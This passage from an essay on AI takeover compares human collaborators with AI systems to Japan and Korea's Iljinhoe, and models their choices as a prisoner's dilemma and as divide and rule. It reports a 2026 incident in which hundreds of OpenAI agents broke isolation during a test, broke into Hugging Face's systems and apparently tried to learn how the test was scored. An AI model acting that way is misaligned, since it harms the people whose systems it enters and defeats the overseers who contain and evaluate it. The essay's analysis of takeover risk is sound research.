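| A barrier that no conduct removes | Race | Being Korean | Possibly being human |
| Whether the powerful can withdraw what they gave | They could end the alliance, but not easily bring back their courts | Yes, with one order | Probably yes |

### What the powerful can take back

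Britain could end its alliance with Japan, and did in the 1920s. But to reopen its consular courts there after Japanese judges began trying British subjects in 1899, it would have had to threaten or fight a country with a modern army and navy. Japan therefore did not need British goodwill to keep those courts closed. Force alone was not always enough, though. In 1895, when Japan had no ally, it had to return the Liaodong Peninsula.

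The Iljinhoe's members could withhold taxes but could not resist an army. Helping Japan also made the Iljinhoe more dependent on Japan, because other Koreans attacked its members as traitors. Human helpers of AI systems would probably have the same problem, because the more they harmed other people, the fewer people would shelter them if the AI systems turned on them.

Even reliable payments from AI systems would not give helpers standing, because the systems could stop paying. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over someone, and notes that on one view a person who holds such power dominates others even without using it. On that view, AI systems would dominate even a helper they always treated well.

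A government that kept its own weapons, power stations and computers might hold on to its gains as Japan did. But its own force would then protect it, whether or not it helped AI systems rule anyone.

### How long AI systems would need the help

When Britain no longer needed the alliance, Japan still had its own courts, tariff autonomy and permanent seat on the League's Council. The Iljinhoe had nothing comparable to rely on when Japan stopped needing it.

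Bales argues that an AI system might want power over humans either to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it. Both reasons apply only within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A system below the zone is too weak to control people, while one above it can do the work better itself and has little to fear from them. Bales thinks AI might pass through this zone as it improves, but he also considers that the zone may not exist, because any system able to control humans would already be too capable to need them.

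The period in which AI systems want human labour or fear human resistance may end. This matters more to human helpers than to anyone else, because their job is to control the people who provide that labour or might resist. After that period, AI systems might leave humans alone or take the land and energy that humans live on, but either way they would have little use for human overseers.

Bales adds that even within the zone, AI systems might do better by trading with people than by forcing them to work, partly because humans under attack could retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. AI systems that relied on trade would have less need for human police.

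Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, is more hopeful that humans could remain useful. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that people would gladly trade with ants if they could talk to them, in response to sceptics who often say that powerful AI will no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. She guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other.

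Grace accepts that ants can do things people can't, such as cleaning inside pipes, and that humans may eventually have no such advantage over AI. But she points out that AI systems might become very powerful before they can do everything humans do, which would leave people some niche uses for a while. Even someone with no special skill could be worth paying to get out of the way. Japan made such deals in Taiwan, offering pardons and land to guerrillas who stopped fighting, but it later killed many of them.

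Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that having something to sell is not enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares humans hoping to buy their sunlight from AI systems to someone hoping to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the Oreo is worth $77 to Arnault, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, cheap robot guards would hold down what human guards could charge, perhaps below what they need to live on.

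Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how much AI systems still need human workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic. Physical work may also be automated, since a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But OpenAI also calls humans "still central" to its research, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently finished work can need substantial correction. The research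 organisation METR found that Anthropic's staff still used its models mainly as assistants, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). None of these figures measures how long AI systems would need people to control other people.

Throughout its rule, Japan needed Koreans to grow crops, pay taxes and serve in its police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even history's worst governments relied on people, which left those people some influence. If AI systems could run an economy without human workers, people who resisted them would have less influence than the Korean demonstrators of 1919, and those who helped them would have less than the Iljinhoe.

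### Catching up with the powerful

Japan closed much of the gap with the Western powers in the fifty years after Perry's visit because Western companies sold it weapons, Western advisers taught its officers and lawyers, and its people could learn anything that Europeans could. The Iljinhoe had no such opportunity under a Japanese government that had disbanded even the Korean army.

Catching up with AI systems would be harder for humans than catching up with the Western powers was for Japan. A person needs years of training to become an expert, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, is most worried by two changes happening together. Intellectual work becomes cheap and plentiful, so each person's share of it shrinks, and much of it comes from AI agents (her "new guys") whose values nobody knows. She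 expects those agents to end up controlling most of the new intellectual work.

Humans could try to keep up by using AI systems themselves, much as Japan bought British ships. But unlike a battleship, an AI system might have goals of its own, and a human group that relied on one for defence would have to trust it not to side with other AI systems.

Even after Japan caught up with the Western powers, the United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924 because of their ancestry. Koreans who had supported union with Japan were still not treated as equals of the Japanese. AI systems might likewise exclude humans just for being human, whatever they had done. It is unknown whether they would. They might judge humans only by ability, but that would not help those who could not keep up.

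People who offered help after AI systems had taken control would resemble the Iljinhoe more than Japan. They would have no force of their own, their usefulness would probably end, and they could appeal only to the systems that had betrayed them. People today are in a stronger position than either Japan or the Iljinhoe was, because AI systems still depend on humans for electricity, chips and repairs. A group that used this advantage to help AI systems take control would be giving up its own bargaining power.

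### An illustration with two human groups

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows why people might help anyway. Suppose AI systems cannot rule two human groups, A and B, without help from at least one of them. The payoffs are yearly amounts of anything the groups value.

| | B refuses to help | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses to help** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 12 |
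| **A helps** | A gets 12, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B refuses, A gets 12 by helping and 10 by refusing. If B helps, A gets 4 by helping and 2 by refusing. Helping is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both help and get 4 each, although they would each have got 10 if both had refused.

The AI systems can reward a lone helper while giving up little. When only A helps, B loses 8 and A gains 2, which leaves 6 for the AI systems if nothing is wasted. When both help, the AI systems take 12 and give neither a bonus.

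Suppose that helpers eventually stop being useful, and that any helper gets only 2 a year from then on. If a helper stays useful for a share *w* of the time, a group that helps while the other refuses averages 12*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 10*w*, a year. Each group gets 10 a year if both refuse, so helping while the other refuses is better only if *w* is above 0.8. Over forty years, a helper would have to stay useful for more than 32. If it were useful for only 20 of those years, it would average 7 a year, and refusing would be the better choice as long as the other group also refused.

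Below 80 per cent, joint refusal is therefore stable, meaning that neither group gains by switching on its own. Joint helping is also stable, because a group that helps alongside the other averages 2 + 2*w*, more than the 2 it would get by refusing alone. Which outcome the groups reach depends on whether each trusts the other to refuse. If helpers stay useful for half the time, A does better to refuse if it thinks the chance that B will also refuse is above 25 per cent. If they stay useful for 70 per cent of the time, that chance must be above about 58 per cent.

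Japan found the Iljinhoe useful for about six of the 41 years from 1904 to 1945. Koo Hsien-jung, the merchant who guided Japanese troops into Taipei, kept his rewards for the remaining 42 years of his life. Helping may therefore be a good choice for a person who cares only about his own lifetime, even when it is a bad choice for his group.

The result also depends on refusal keeping the AI systems from gaining control. In the example it does, so groups that both refuse keep 10 a year forever. Suppose instead that the AI systems will be able to manage without human help by the time helpers stop being useful, and will then reduce everyone to 2. Two groups that refuse would average 2 + 8*w* each, while a lone helper would still average 2 + 10*w*, so helping would again always be the better choice. The Iljinhoe was in something like this position. Japan had troops in Korea before the society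 existed, and its cabinet had decided on annexation before the society petitioned for union, so refusing would probably not have prevented annexation. Humans who still control the things AI systems depend on have more reason to think that refusing would make a difference.

### Divide and rule

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models how a kleptocrat, a ruler who takes his citizens' wealth for himself, can exploit this kind of distrust to stay in power even though the citizens could remove him by acting together. In the model, if one group proposes to depose the ruler, he taxes that group heavily and uses the money to buy the other's support. Each group can foresee this, so neither makes the proposal. The ruler may never have to pay the bribe, and both groups stay poor.

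The illustration is simpler than the model because its rewards are fixed, whereas the ruler in the model chooses whom to punish and whom to pay. In both, the victims fund the bribe. Certain conditions also make divide and rule easier in the model, and two of them could apply to AI systems. One is income that does not depend on the citizens, such as oil or foreign aid. AI systems that ran profitable companies would have such an income. If they used it to raise a lone helper's reward from 12 to 15, helping would be worthwhile whenever usefulness lasted more than about 62 per cent of the time, instead of 80 per cent.

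The other condition is shortsightedness. A group that ignores the years after its usefulness ends behaves as if *w* were 1, so helping always seems the better choice to it. The Iljinhoe's leaders may have made this mistake, though by 1909 they had few other options.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that weak institutions make divide and rule possible. In the illustration, reliably fining a lone helper more than 2 a year would remove the advantage of helping when the rest of the group refused, even if the helper stayed useful forever. The penalty would have to deter people before they helped, whereas Korean guerrillas attacked the Iljinhoe only after it had sided with Japan.

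### Reasons to reject the comparison

Humans design AI systems, whereas nobody in Korea designed the officials who ruled it. Humans can decide how to train these systems, test them before release and keep unsafe ones out of use. If they do this well, there may never be any AI rule for humans to help with. Bales mentions several ways this could happen. For example, developers might control a system's goals well enough to ensure at least minimal respect for humans, or training might limit the means it would use. He sets these possibilities aside to ask what would follow if they failed, but he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

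This is the best reason to reject the comparison, but its strength depends on how reliable the training is. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, hundreds of OpenAI's agents together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that the time it spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and grew faster after it responded to that incident. Humans could also lose some influence over training if AI systems did more of the work of building their successors.

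Some AI systems might have no reason to rule anyone. Bales distinguishes goals by their scope. A system advising on one share purchase within the next minute gains nothing from controlling a country, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might benefit from doing so. Japan's aims in Asia were closer to the unlimited kind, since each new territory gave it a new border to defend. Which kind of goal future AI systems will have is an open question.

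AI systems might also care about human welfare, in which case they would have little reason to reward people for subordinating others. But Japan promised to promote the welfare of Koreans in the same agreements that took away their government. Bales discusses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their good. Koreans had not consented to the resident-general and could not dismiss him. Humans under a well-meaning AI they could not switch off might be safe and well fed, but they would still depend on it continuing to mean well.

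AI systems may not unite against humans. Systems trained by rival companies for different purposes might be as divided as the Western powers were over Japan. Bales suggests that humans could ally with some systems against others, and that systems that cared about people might build institutions to restrain those that did not.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can work together without permission, but not that they see humans as the other side. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They all came from one company, however, and METR, which investigated, thought they were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.
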